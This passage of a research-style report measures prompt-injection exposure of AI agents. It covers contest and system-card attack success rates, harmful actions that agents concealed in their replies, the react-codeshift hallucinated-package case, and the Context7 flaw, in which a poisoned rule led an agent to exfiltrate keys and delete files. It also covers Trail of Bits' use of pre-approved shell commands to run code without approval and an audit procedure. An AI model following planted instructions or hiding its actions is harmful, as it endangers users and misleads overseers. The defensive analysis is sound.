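Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, knew exactly which action to aim for, and could watch the model's response and try again. Few real attackers have these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, which get only one turn with the agent.

The contest also shows how much a success rate depends on what the testers divide by. Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, the lowest rate of any model, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and at least once in all 37 scenarios. Gemini therefore looks 17 times as vulnerable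 as Claude when measured by attempt, but less than three times as vulnerable when measured by scenario.

The rates are also lower because an attack counts as successful only if the agent's reply hides it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those, which gives the 8.5% rate. Concealment matters if someone reads each reply and could still undo the damage. If the support agent issues refunds with nobody watching, the 16% figure is more relevant.

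### One attempt or two hundred

If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table compares this formula with Gray Swan's results for strong attacks on Opus 4.5, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports them.

| Attempts | Actual rate | Rate the formula predicts |
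|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is close at ten attempts but far off at 100, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose attacks worked 9.4% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. A single attempt would succeed 4.7% of the time on average, and ten attempts would succeed in 31% of cases, but the rate could never exceed 50%. Opus 4.6's results on computer use follow the same pattern. From a single-attempt rate of 17.8%, the formula predicts 86% after ten attempts, but the actual rate was 78.6% even after 200, so the rate for many attempts can't safely be estimated from the rate for one.

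The rate per hostile call, which the exposure formula uses, suits harms that add up, such as fraudulent refunds. The rate over many attempts is more useful when a single hijack can complete the harm, as in the theft of a database.

A workflow instruction can give the attacker those extra attempts. In the earlier example, where someone had corrupted 1 in 1,000 documentation calls, the new line in the support company's instructions raised the number of hostile calls from 10 to 150 per 100,000 tasks. At Opus 4.5's rates, ten attempts produce at least one success about a third of the time, and 100 attempts nearly two-thirds of the time. The comparison is rough because an agent that reads one planted page 150 times does not face 150 different attacks, but repetition probably still helps the attacker. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, which suggests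 that the same text can fail on one reading and work on another.

### Results for newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests. In OpenAI's own test, an automated attacker called GPT-Red hid instructions in outside content that the model read during its tasks. These attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, down from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The other test used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests earlier in 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

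Astra improved about 18-fold on OpenAI's test but only threefold on Gray Swan's. One possible reason is that OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so the model had already been exposed to the kind of attacker used in the test. People wrote Gray Swan's attacks before OpenAI released Astra, so the results don't show what someone could achieve by adapting attacks to it.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, failure rates also depended on how the attack reached the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions. It failed on 3.77% of attacks that arrived through tools, about 75 times the direct rate. Two related models, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of tool-borne attacks. Astra had a smaller gap,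 failing on 0.01% of direct attacks and 0.21% of indirect ones. A workflow instruction changes what the agent reads through its tools, and these models are weaker against attacks that arrive that way.

Anthropic's recent models do better on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Comparing the 2.0% with Astra's 8.5% is fairer than most comparisons between developers, since both figures count 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. The two developers may still have used different attacks or safeguards.

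Anthropic also publishes separate attack success rates for several surfaces, with and without safeguards. Safeguards are programs around the model that, for example, scan incoming text for hidden instructions or block dangerous actions. The figures below come from press reports on the system cards, by The Decoder for Opus 5 and by VentureBeat for the older models.

| Model and surface | What the rate counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
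|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, browser | Each attempt | 3.7% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Each attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | A single attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | Any success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The success rate for Opus 5 is probably a share of attempts rather than scenarios, but this is inferred from tests of other models. Anthropic's browser test for Opus 4.8 included ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, or 1,290 in all. The Decoder reports a rate of 0.93% for Sonnet 5, which matches 12 successes in 1,290 attempts but doesn't match any whole number of scenarios out of 129.

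Anthropic similarly reports in the Opus 5 card that resistance to prompt injection improved more than anything else in its agent safety tests.

Many operators will not get the rates in the last column. VentureBeat notes that the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 applies to Anthropic's own products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork. A company that builds an agent through Anthropic's programming interface gets the model without those products' safeguards. If the support company did this and let its agent browse the web, 31.5% would be the better initial estimate until it had tested its own protections.

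### Which surfaces are easiest to attack

Browsers are likely to be hard to protect. Anthropic points out that every page, advertisement and embedded document could carry an attack, and that a hijacked browser agent can do many things, such as fill in forms and download files. This is consistent with the Opus 4.8 results without safeguards, where attacks succeeded much more often in the browser than in coding.

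In the contest, 4.82% of attempts across all models succeeded against agents that called tools in areas such as shopping, healthcare and finance, compared with 3.13% against agents that operated a computer through its screen and 2.51% against coding agents. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher rate for computer use (16.2%) than for tool use (8.9%), as did Opus 4.5. The participants chose what to attack, so some of the differences may reflect where they put their effort. Dziemian and colleagues also suspect that their coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, resembled material that the models had seen in safety training.

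An operator needs to know the attack success rate for its own model on the surface its agent uses, and can't assume that a newer model will be safer. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 easier to attack in coding than Opus 4.7.

For many combinations of model and surface, no developer has published a suitable rate. Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no number, though *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind evaluates its models against hostile instructions in untrusted data. OpenAI used to report a score for connectors, which link a model to outside services. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 against attacks OpenAI already knew about, down from 0.998 for the previous model. OpenAI has since retired that test because recent models do so well on it.

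Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by replaying old attacks. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the contest and ran them against every model in it, plus two that had not taken part. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. These rates are far higher than the contest's because the researchers replayed only attacks that had already succeeded.

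The same experiment showed that an attack that works on one target can also work on many others. Participants found 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, and these worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. When many operators send their agents to the same source, a single text there could hijack agents that run on different models.

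### What zero successes can show

With safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If attacks succeed at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This approximation is called the rule of three, and for 129 scenarios it gives 2.3%.

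If Anthropic again made ten attempts in each scenario, dividing by 1,290 gives a limit of 0.23%. But ten attempts in the same scenario are less informative than attempts in ten different ones if some scenarios are much easier to break than others, as the results for Opus 4.5 suggest. A cautious operator would put the limit for a single attempt between 0.23% and 2.3%.

The difference matters for an agent that often encounters hostile text. With 150 hostile calls per 100,000 tasks, an attack success rate of 2.3% would produce three or four hijacks per 100,000 tasks, while a rate of 0.23% would produce about one per 300,000.

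The rule of three also assumes that the test is a fair sample of the attacks the agent will face, but real attackers keep only the texts that work. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have easily bypassed defences with a previously reported attack success rate of 0%.

### How a system prompt changes resistance

None of these results compares the same attacks under different operator instructions. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, made that comparison for phishing, a related problem. Litvak tested 11 models on 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones under each of ten prompting strategies, for a total of 220,000 judgments. For each email, the model answered 1 to proceed with the link or 0 to block it.

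The phishing emails combined real malicious links with text written by a language model. They were meant to deceive a human reader and contained no hidden instructions for the model being tested, so the study measured how well a model judges hostile content and did not test prompt injection.

With ordinary prompts, GPT-4o-mini was the weakest detector of the 11 models. It let through under 1% of the phishing emails when its prompt put security first, but 97% when the prompt described it as an executive assistant whose main concern was avoiding delays. The table shows averages across all 11 models for four of the prompts.

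| Prompt | Phishing emails let through | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

The security-first prompt stopped most of the phishing but also blocked more than half of the legitimate email, which few companies would accept. The efficiency prompt, the kind a manager might write without thinking about security, did worse than minimal instructions on both measures.

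In a separate test on two Gemini models, Litvak varied the system prompt and the wording of each request independently. A security-focused system prompt raised the models' phishing detection rates by 32 and 37 percentage points, while a security-focused request raised them by 1 and 11 points.

OpenAI found that instructions can also make an agent safer without telling it to be suspicious of everything. In simulated office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended harmful outcome in 18.8% of cases. This fell to 8.0% when its instructions included a policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval, and unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate of harmful outcomes was already low and fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. The tasks were difficult because they involved ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, so the results provide little evidence about planted attacks. In practice,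 the benefit would also depend on users reading the approval requests carefully.

### A rule that attackers can satisfy

Litvak next tried more specific prompts. One told the model to check whether the sender's domain matched the domain of the link. With this rule, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate ones.

An attacker can satisfy the rule by registering one domain and using it for both the sender's address and the link. Seventy-three of the phishing emails used this method, and GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1% of them. Litvak also collected longer answers from models that had let such emails through, and 98% of the answers were consistent with the rule. The models had followed the instruction, but it relied on something the attacker controlled.

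The rule also looked better in the benchmark than it would in many real inboxes. The sender's domain matched the link's in 98.4% of the benchmark's legitimate emails, but real colleagues often link to shared documents or video calls on other sites. When Litvak tested 100 legitimate emails with mismatched domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89.

A narrow rule of this kind could make already cautious models worse at catching phishing. Claude Haiku 4.5's detection rate fell from 94.6% to 75.4%. Litvak argues that the model had replaced a broad assessment with a single check. That may be right, but Haiku had also blocked 81.2% of legitimate emails with the ordinary prompts, so some of the decline could mean that it no longer blocked nearly every email.

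An instruction that names a source could create a similar weakness if it leads the agent to treat text from that source as safe, because the agent would then trust text from anyone who can edit the source.

Litvak's results make this plausible but don't measure it. The emails were synthetic, and each model gave a single yes-or-no verdict without tools or a task to finish. The prompts also told the models how to judge a message, whereas a workflow instruction usually tells an agent only where to look. A direct test would plant the same text on the same documentation page and compare the attack success rate with and without the operator's instruction.

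## Which tools deployed agents use, and cases where instructions led them to an exposed one

An attack success rate matters only for surfaces that an agent uses. Public evidence of what agents use comes from download counts and agent logs, and most of it concerns coding agents. Security researchers have reported a few cases in which an instruction sent agents to something an attacker could have controlled. As far as anyone knows, the researchers found these before any attacker did.

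### Downloads of MCP servers

For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers had published on MCP servers between November 2024, when the protocol appeared, and February 2026. Most came from the code-hosting site GitHub and the rest from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Stein started with 73,338 candidate servers and kept 19,388 after removing duplicates, servers with no GitHub stars, and entries that a language model judged to be only documentation or unrelated code.

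The model also sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human validators agreed with 81% of these labels.

To estimate use, Stein looked up downloads for 3,854 of the servers on npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages. The 13 most popular servers on npm, about 1% of those counted, accounted for 79.3% of all npm downloads. On PyPI, the top 13 accounted for 42.9%. These figures suggest that a few servers already have enough users to attract attackers.

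Action tools make up 36% of the published tools but 65% of downloads, up from 27% in November 2024. Much of the growth came from tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. Reading is still a significant risk, because a tool that clicks a link also returns the next page to the model, even though Stein classifies it as an action tool.

The 65% also depends on how Stein estimated tool use. The registries record server installations but not which tools the agents then called, so Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a calendar server has nine tools that change events and one that reads them, installing it for an agent that only reads the calendar would still add nine uses to the action total and one to perception.

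Downloads are a rough guide to calls for other reasons too. A developer might install a server once and call it thousands of times, while an automated test might install a fresh copy every night and never call it. Registry counts also leave out cached copies, servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors in products such as Claude's chat app. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers try out. Software and IT tools made up about 80% of the uses counted by Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads on npm and PyPI. An operator therefore can't treat a server's share of downloads as its share of any particular agent's traffic.

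### Tool calls in session logs

Researchers can count tool calls directly from logs, and several large collections are now public. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) contains nearly 18,000 sessions from 589 users, mostly of Claude Code, who chose to make their logs public. About 16% of the sessions came from one repository, owned by the company that makes the logging tool.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions of coding agents that run on GitHub's servers, nearly all from GitHub's own Copilot agent. GitHub displays these logs on public repositories, so the researchers didn't depend on volunteers and could include failed sessions. A third, much smaller source, *Agents for Everyone* (2026), reports on 153 session files from a workshop where curators of biological data used Claude Code.

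| | Open-source developers | GitHub's cloud agents | Curators' workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 2.0 million | 28.5 million | 5,816 |
| Shell commands | 46% | 37% | 47% |
| Reading, searching and changing files | 39% | 40% | 27% |
| MCP tools | 1.4% | no figure | 13% |
| Web search and page fetching | 0.3% | no figure | 4% |

Each group of researchers sorted the calls into categories that don't exactly match the others', but shell commands and file operations clearly dominate all three collections. The open-source developers' agents made only 1.4% of their calls to MCP tools, so Stein's download figures describe a small part of what these agents do. The dedicated web tools received about one call for every two or three sessions.

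Outside text can also reach an agent through the commands it runs. Baumann and colleagues counted 31,556 shell commands that used network programs such as curl, more than four times the number of calls to the web tools. Another 10.5% of all calls ran git or GitHub's command-line program, which can fetch issues and comments written by strangers, and 5.9% ran build tools and package managers, some of which download other people's code. Many of these commands never encounter hostile content, but an operator who looked only at the web tools would miss them all.

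Tool names are a poor unit for measuring how concentrated agent traffic is. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of 43 developers' coding agents, found that three tools accounted for over 80% of Claude's calls and 95% of Codex's. If one of the three is a general shell, its share covers everything from listing a folder to installing a package from the internet. Agents also divide the same work among tools differently, so Gloaguen and colleagues had to map the tool names of Codex and Qwen Code onto those of Claude Code before comparing the agents.

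A specialised agent's tool use can differ greatly from the average. In the workshop, 13% of the calls went to one MCP server that looks up standard terms for describing biological data. That was about nine times the share of all MCP tools combined among the open-source developers. The curators needed those terms for their work, and the exercises may have encouraged the lookups. The support company's agent might likewise send most of its calls to one documentation server, even if coding agents hardly ever use one.

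None of these collections can show how much of the traffic the instructions caused, because outsiders can see where many calls went but not what the agent had been told to do. Richards and colleagues point out that GitHub often doesn't store an agent's custom instruction file with the session record. They also mention *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (2026), a study by Microsoft researchers that covers 13.5 million Copilot conversations but gives only totals, not prompts or tool inputs.

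### What context files ask for

The rest of the evidence comes from the instructions themselves, which nobody has matched to the logs. Besides test procedures, the files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues studied most often contained implementation details (70.8% of files) and software architecture (68.1%). Performance requirements appeared in 14.5% of files, about as rarely as security requirements.

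A workflow instruction to run the tests leads an agent to run shell commands. This is consistent with the large share of shell commands in the logs and the earlier finding that agents use a tool more when a context file names it, though agents would run many shell commands anyway. The instruction also affects a different attack surface from one about documentation, because tests run the project's own code and the packages it depends on. An attacker who had corrupted one of those packages would benefit from the extra calls.

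The files are also hard to read. The median file for Claude Code has 485 words and rates as "difficult" on a standard readability formula, and one project's file runs to 329 lines in 74 sections. A reviewer could easily overlook one bad command in a file like that, and skills can pass between projects with even less review.

### A package that did not exist

On October 17, 2025, a developer added 47 model-written skills to a public collection of instructions for agents. At least two of them included instructions to run react-codeshift using npx, a command that downloads a JavaScript package and runs it. No package had that name, and the model had apparently combined the names of two real ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

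In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes registering the missing name with a harmless package on January 14, 2026, before an attacker could. By then, 237 repositories contained the command, none of them a major project. Roughly 100 were copies of the original collection that kept the file in the same place. One user had copied it into more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese.

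The new package had about 74 downloads on its first day, which Eriksen attributes to security scanners and services that copy the whole registry. It had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 downloads over the next five days. Eriksen says packages registered under invented names normally get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day and then none, and concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skill.

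That conclusion is plausible, but the downloads alone can't establish it. The comparison with other invented names is good evidence that something besides routine scanning was requesting the package. However, the published counts don't distinguish an agent from a developer who read the skill and typed the command, and Eriksen says most people would approve the installation too. With only twelve downloads, a late scanner or one curious person could account for several. The best reason to suspect agents is that the name appeared in skill files, which people write for agents to follow. Aikido sells protection against this kind of threat, so it has an interest in the more alarming reading.

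Twelve downloads in five days is about one a day for every 100 repositories. The true number of attempts may be higher, since npx can reuse a copy it has already downloaded. Even so, most of the copied skills probably went unused, and the number of repositories that contain an instruction is a poor measure of how many calls it causes.

A single call could still have been enough for an attacker. A model may refuse to act on a prompt injection, but this skill's instruction was to run the package directly, so any harmful code in it would have run immediately. In the exposure formula, the number of calls was tiny, but the chance of a successful attack would have been close to 100% on a machine without other protection. The instruction also gave the attacker the target, because hardly any agent would have requested that exact name without it.

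A skill can also lead a model to invent package names, even if it names no packages itself. In *Harmless Yet Harmful*, Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly reword an ordinary skill from an online marketplace, keeping the versions that caused the most invented names. The final wording encouraged coding models to be imaginative and thorough. With one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the share of responses with at least one nonexistent package rose from 3.5% to 57.8%.

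The number of different names the model invented rose from 232 to 2,707, and each appeared about 1.8 times on average, up from 1.4. Nearly a quarter of the names recurred across four models, whereas none did with the original skill. Repetition helps attackers because they have to guess a name before they can register it.

The effect carried over to complete agents. In tests with Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands, the rate at which the agent tried to install an invented package rose from 1–3% to 60–91%. Hsu and colleagues searched for the most harmful wording, so these figures show what a malicious author could achieve, not what a typical skill does. Only one of the scanners they tried flagged the reworded skills.

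Even after the rewording, an attacker would have had to choose among thousands of names that each appeared only once or twice. The react-codeshift skill was far more predictable, because every agent that followed it would request the same package.

### The documentation server that passed on strangers' instructions

Context7 is an MCP server that gives coding agents up-to-date documentation for software libraries. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reported that it had about 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million npm downloads. Stein counted 78 million downloads across all MCP servers with available data, so Context7 may account for around a tenth of the total if the two counts are comparable.

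The Context7 server let library maintainers attach custom rules to help AI assistants understand the documentation. The security company Noma found that Context7 delivered these rules to agents unchanged. Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library and write rules for it. In Noma's demonstration, a coding assistant looked up a poisoned library, then searched the developer's machine for files containing passwords and keys, sent their contents to the attacker and deleted local files. Noma named the flaw ContextCrush.

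Following Context7's own setup advice could expose agents to the flaw. Its *Best Practices* tells developers to add a rule to CLAUDE.md or its equivalent so that they don't have to request the server in every prompt. The example rule begins "Always use Context7 MCP when I need library/API documentation" and also covers code generation, setup and configuration. Copies of the guide from before Noma's report already include this rule. In later versions, developers don't have to paste it, because Context7's setup command installs a skill that sends the agent to the server for questions about libraries.

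The rule closely resembles the line that OpenAI supplies for its own documentation server. However, OpenAI's server carries material from one publisher, while Context7 passed on rules from anybody who registered a library. Two operators could therefore add almost the same sentence to a context file and take on very different risks, without being able to tell from the wording.

The rule made agents contact Context7 more often, but an agent received a poisoned rule only if it looked up the attacker's library. The attacker therefore needed a library that people would ask about or that the server might confuse with a real one. Noma warned that attackers could manipulate the popularity rankings and trust scores that make a library look credible. Still, Context7's total traffic would greatly overstate the exposure from one poisoned entry. A better measure is the number of calls that return that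 entry, but nobody has published this number for any library.

A more specific instruction might have reduced the risk. According to the same guide, developers can give a library's exact identifier, and the server then skips matching a name to an entry. An agent that always used the genuine library's identifier would be harder to lure to an imitation, although the genuine library's maintainers could still have written a harmful rule.

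Noma reported the flaw on February 18, 2026. Upstash, the company that runs Context7, started work the next day and released a fix on February 23. It now filters the custom rules. Infosecurity Magazine found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in a real attack.

The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) did not publish an entry on the flaw until August 18, almost six months after the fix, so operators who relied on it for warnings would have learned of the problem late. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026) covers Context7 up to version 2.1.2 and lists a severity score of 6.4 out of 10, or medium. The score comes from the security company VulnCheck, and NVD has not added its own. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* credits a Noma researcher with the discovery.

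Infosecurity Magazine had called the flaw critical. VulnCheck's rating may differ partly because, like the older measures of attack surface, it doesn't depend on how many agents use the server. The rating records serious damage to the systems connected to Context7 but none to Context7 itself.

### Commands approved in advance

Operators and vendors also decide which calls an agent may make without approval. Many coding agents have a list of shell commands that run automatically, typically ones for finding files, searching text or reading a project's history. These commands are fast and seem harmless.

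The security firm Trail of Bits tested this arrangement in 2025. Its *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* describes attacks on three popular agents, which the firm doesn't name because the vendors were still dealing with the flaws. (RCE stands for remote code execution, in which an attacker runs a program of their choice on someone else's machine.) A single prompt made each agent use a permitted command to run other code, and no approval request appeared.

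The flaw was that the agents approved commands without checking their options carefully enough. Common programs have dozens of options, a few of which start other programs or write files. One of the three agents blocked the options its developers knew were dangerous, but they had missed some. Trail of Bits doesn't think this kind of filtering can succeed and recommends running the agent in a sandbox, as Codex does.

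The researchers typed the hostile prompts themselves. They say the same text also works when placed in code comments, repositories or logs, which would make it an indirect prompt injection, but the published examples show only prompts typed directly.

Traffic matters less here than in the other cases. An attacker who gets text into the prompt can tell the agent which command to run, so an approved command that the agent normally uses once a year would be as useful to them as one it uses every minute. An operator should therefore judge surfaces that bring in text partly by how often the agent uses them, and approved commands by what they can do.

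Frequent use could still help the attacker avoid notice. In Baumann and colleagues' data, file commands, text searches and git or GitHub commands made up about 30% of all calls. Developers have the most reason to approve these commands in advance, because the approval requests would otherwise interrupt them most often. One misused git command would then be hard to spot among thousands of normal ones, especially in a log that left out the commands' options. This is an inference, since the data don't show which commands the developers had approved.

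### Workflows that start with a stranger's text

Some workflows give the agent outside text from the first step. Richards and colleagues found that 18.0% of sessions on GitHub's platform began when someone assigned the agent an issue (a bug report or request), and another 29.5% began when someone mentioned the agent in a comment on a proposed code change. Strangers can file issues on many public repositories, so the task description may contain an attacker's words. The attack on GitHub's MCP server that Willison described used a public issue of this kind.

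A developer who assigns an issue to an agent has had the chance to read it first. That check disappears if a team tells the agent to sort every new issue as it arrives. An attacker can then start a session by filing an issue, rather than waiting for the agent to come across a poisoned page. Some sessions in the data already began without anyone choosing the text, with 1.9% triggered by failed automated checks and 0.3% by security, quality or coverage alerts. Richards and colleagues didn't report how many of the assigned issues came from outsiders or whether any contained an attack.

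An agent that sorts issues reads whatever an attacker submits, so a project that receives five issues a week might be as easy to attack as one that receives 5,000. Traffic share matters more for a source such as a documentation server, where the attacker has to plant text and wait for agents to read it.

### Incidents without a denominator

These cases are not enough to calculate a rate of harm. Eriksen was searching for invented package names, and Noma was examining a popular server. Security companies have good reasons to publish the flaws they find and few reasons to report that they tested a documentation server and found nothing wrong. The published cases are therefore a selection of failures, and the total number of similar instructions is unknown.

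Even for Context7, nobody has reported how many developers added the "always use" rule, how often their agents looked up libraries with custom rules, or whether any of those rules were hostile before the fix. The lack of known victims is only partly reassuring, because a developer might never find out that their agent had copied a file of passwords.

Incident reports also omit the harm that an instruction prevented, because a session in which nothing went wrong doesn't produce one. Without the Context7 rule, an agent might have searched the open web, relied on outdated knowledge or invented a package name. The rule may have protected many developers from those problems while exposing them to another.

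Researchers could begin to fill the gap with public data. Many repositories keep a dated history of their context files, and Richards and colleagues have published logs from tens of thousands of repositories. Researchers could find the day a project added an instruction to always use a certain server, then compare the agent's calls before and after. They would need similar projects without the instruction as a control, because models and tasks also change over time. The comparison would measure how much real instructions shift traffic, but not how often the extra calls met hostile content.

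## How to audit the exposure that instructions create

Outside researchers can often see an agent's tool calls or its instructions, but seldom both. The operator can see both, and can also remove a line to find out what changes. The audit proposed here relies on that advantage and has six steps:

1. List every workflow instruction the agent loads, and check who controls whatever it names.
2. Count the agent's calls to each surface.
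3. Replay the same tasks with and without one instruction.
4. Estimate how often each surface returns text that outsiders wrote.
5. Attack the most important surfaces in a sandbox, using the agent's real prompt.
6. Rank the surfaces by exposure, and repeat the audit when something changes.

Researchers have counted agents' calls, replayed tasks under different instructions and planted test attacks, though mostly for other purposes. No published study appears to have applied all six steps to one deployed agent. The ownership checks and the ranking are inferences from the react-codeshift and Context7 cases and the exposure formula.

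### Step 1: List the instructions and what they name

The list should start from the complete prompt that reaches the model, because workflow instructions can come from the system prompt, context files, skills or tool descriptions. For each one, the operator records who wrote it, what it names and who can change that target. The support company's list might begin like this (the entries are invented):

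| Instruction | Author | What it names | Who can change the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the documentation first | Support team | Documentation server | Staff and two contractors |
| Read past tickets before offering a refund | Support team | Ticket database | Any customer who files a ticket |
| Convert attachments with this command | Author of a downloaded skill | A package in a public registry | Whoever owns the package name |
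| Use this tool for all delivery questions | A courier company | The courier's MCP server | The courier company |

The ticket instruction may deserve the most attention because customers write much of what the agent will read in the ticket database, even though the database is internal and the support team wrote the instruction.

The operator should also check that each named package or address exists. That check would have caught react-codeshift, which did not exist when commands to run it appeared in agent skills. For a server like Context7, the operator also needs to know who supplies the text it returns.

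A company that buys access to a model through a reseller may be running instructions it has never seen. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checked 75 model endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. At 44% of them, the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) did not match the model's official format, and some of these endpoints were adding hidden system prompts. An operator can do a similar check by comparing the number of tokens it sent with the number the provider reports. A persistent surplus suggests that someone has added text, but doesn't show what the text says.

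### What skill scanners can and can't find

Skill scanners, which search skill files for dangerous instructions, can speed up the inventory. For example, *react-modernization* (2026), a scan of one skill published by the security company Snyk, warns that the skill's commands download code from public web addresses and run it. An auditor would want to know this because whoever controls those addresses can change what the agent runs.

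A scanner's overall verdict is much less reliable. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested several scanners on 80 malicious skills and 60 harmless ones:

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a small language model | 68 | 40 |
| YARA, which matches known patterns | 73 | 49 |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 |

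Cisco's scanner found most of the malicious skills, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. At these rates, if one skill in 100 were malicious, fewer than 2% of the scanner's warnings would be correct.

Scanners also disagree with one another. *After the Party* (2026) examined the skill registry of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and found that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 listings they had all checked. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another registry and found that all five flagged only 33 of them.

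Dependencies, the outside packages that a skill relies on, are a particular weakness for scanners. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) reports that two scanners often missed dependency-related problems that showed no obvious signs of malice. The paper presents a competing scanner, which it found performed better. An operator with a dozen skills would probably do better to use a scanner to find the addresses and packages, then check each one by hand.

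Even a perfect detector of malicious skills would miss honest instructions that name a source outsiders can edit.

### Step 2: Count calls, including those inside shell commands

Next, the operator needs to know where the agent's calls go. OpenAI (2026) uses its Codex logs to see which tools and MCP servers its staff's agents use.

Many agents can export their logs through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a record called `execute_tool` for each tool call. The record should contain the tool's name and, where available, its type, its description and an identifier for the call. The call's arguments and result are optional, and both may contain sensitive information.

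The log's optional fields are important for an audit. An operator needs the arguments to see what each shell command did, and needs the result, or some other record of the page, to tell whose text the agent read.

Coding agents tend to leave these details out unless someone asks for them:

- Codex exports no OpenTelemetry logs by default, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*.
- Claude Code has one setting for exporting data and another for the details of tool calls. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that the details include shell commands and the names of skills, MCP servers and their tools, and that this setting is off by default.
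- Copilot in the code editor VS Code omits tool arguments unless the user turns on content capture, as OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* notes.

A log can be incomplete even with every setting on. Anthropic truncates logged arguments to 512 characters each and about 4,000 in total, so an address near the end of a long command could be missing from the log. Anthropic can also pass a tracing identifier to shell commands so that a program's own OpenTelemetry records appear beneath the shell call that started it, but this helps only with programs that keep such records.

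The standard is still changing. It moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release there as of August 21, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a software vendor's blog post. Operators should therefore note which version each log uses, or a renamed field might look like a change in traffic.

To count what happens inside shell calls, an operator can have a language model label each command, as Gloaguen and colleagues did. Their model, GPT-OSS-120B, also assigned each call a purpose, such as installing packages or running tests. It could create categories as it went and produced 334, which the researchers merged into ten. For a security audit, the model should also extract every outside address that each command contacted.

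Someone should check a sample of these labels by hand. If a person agrees with 190 of 200 labels, the model's accuracy is probably between 91% and 97%. The labelling model reads the same outside text as the agent, so it could also follow an instruction hidden there. It should have no tools, so that a hijack could corrupt its labels but do little else.

### Keeping private data out of the audit

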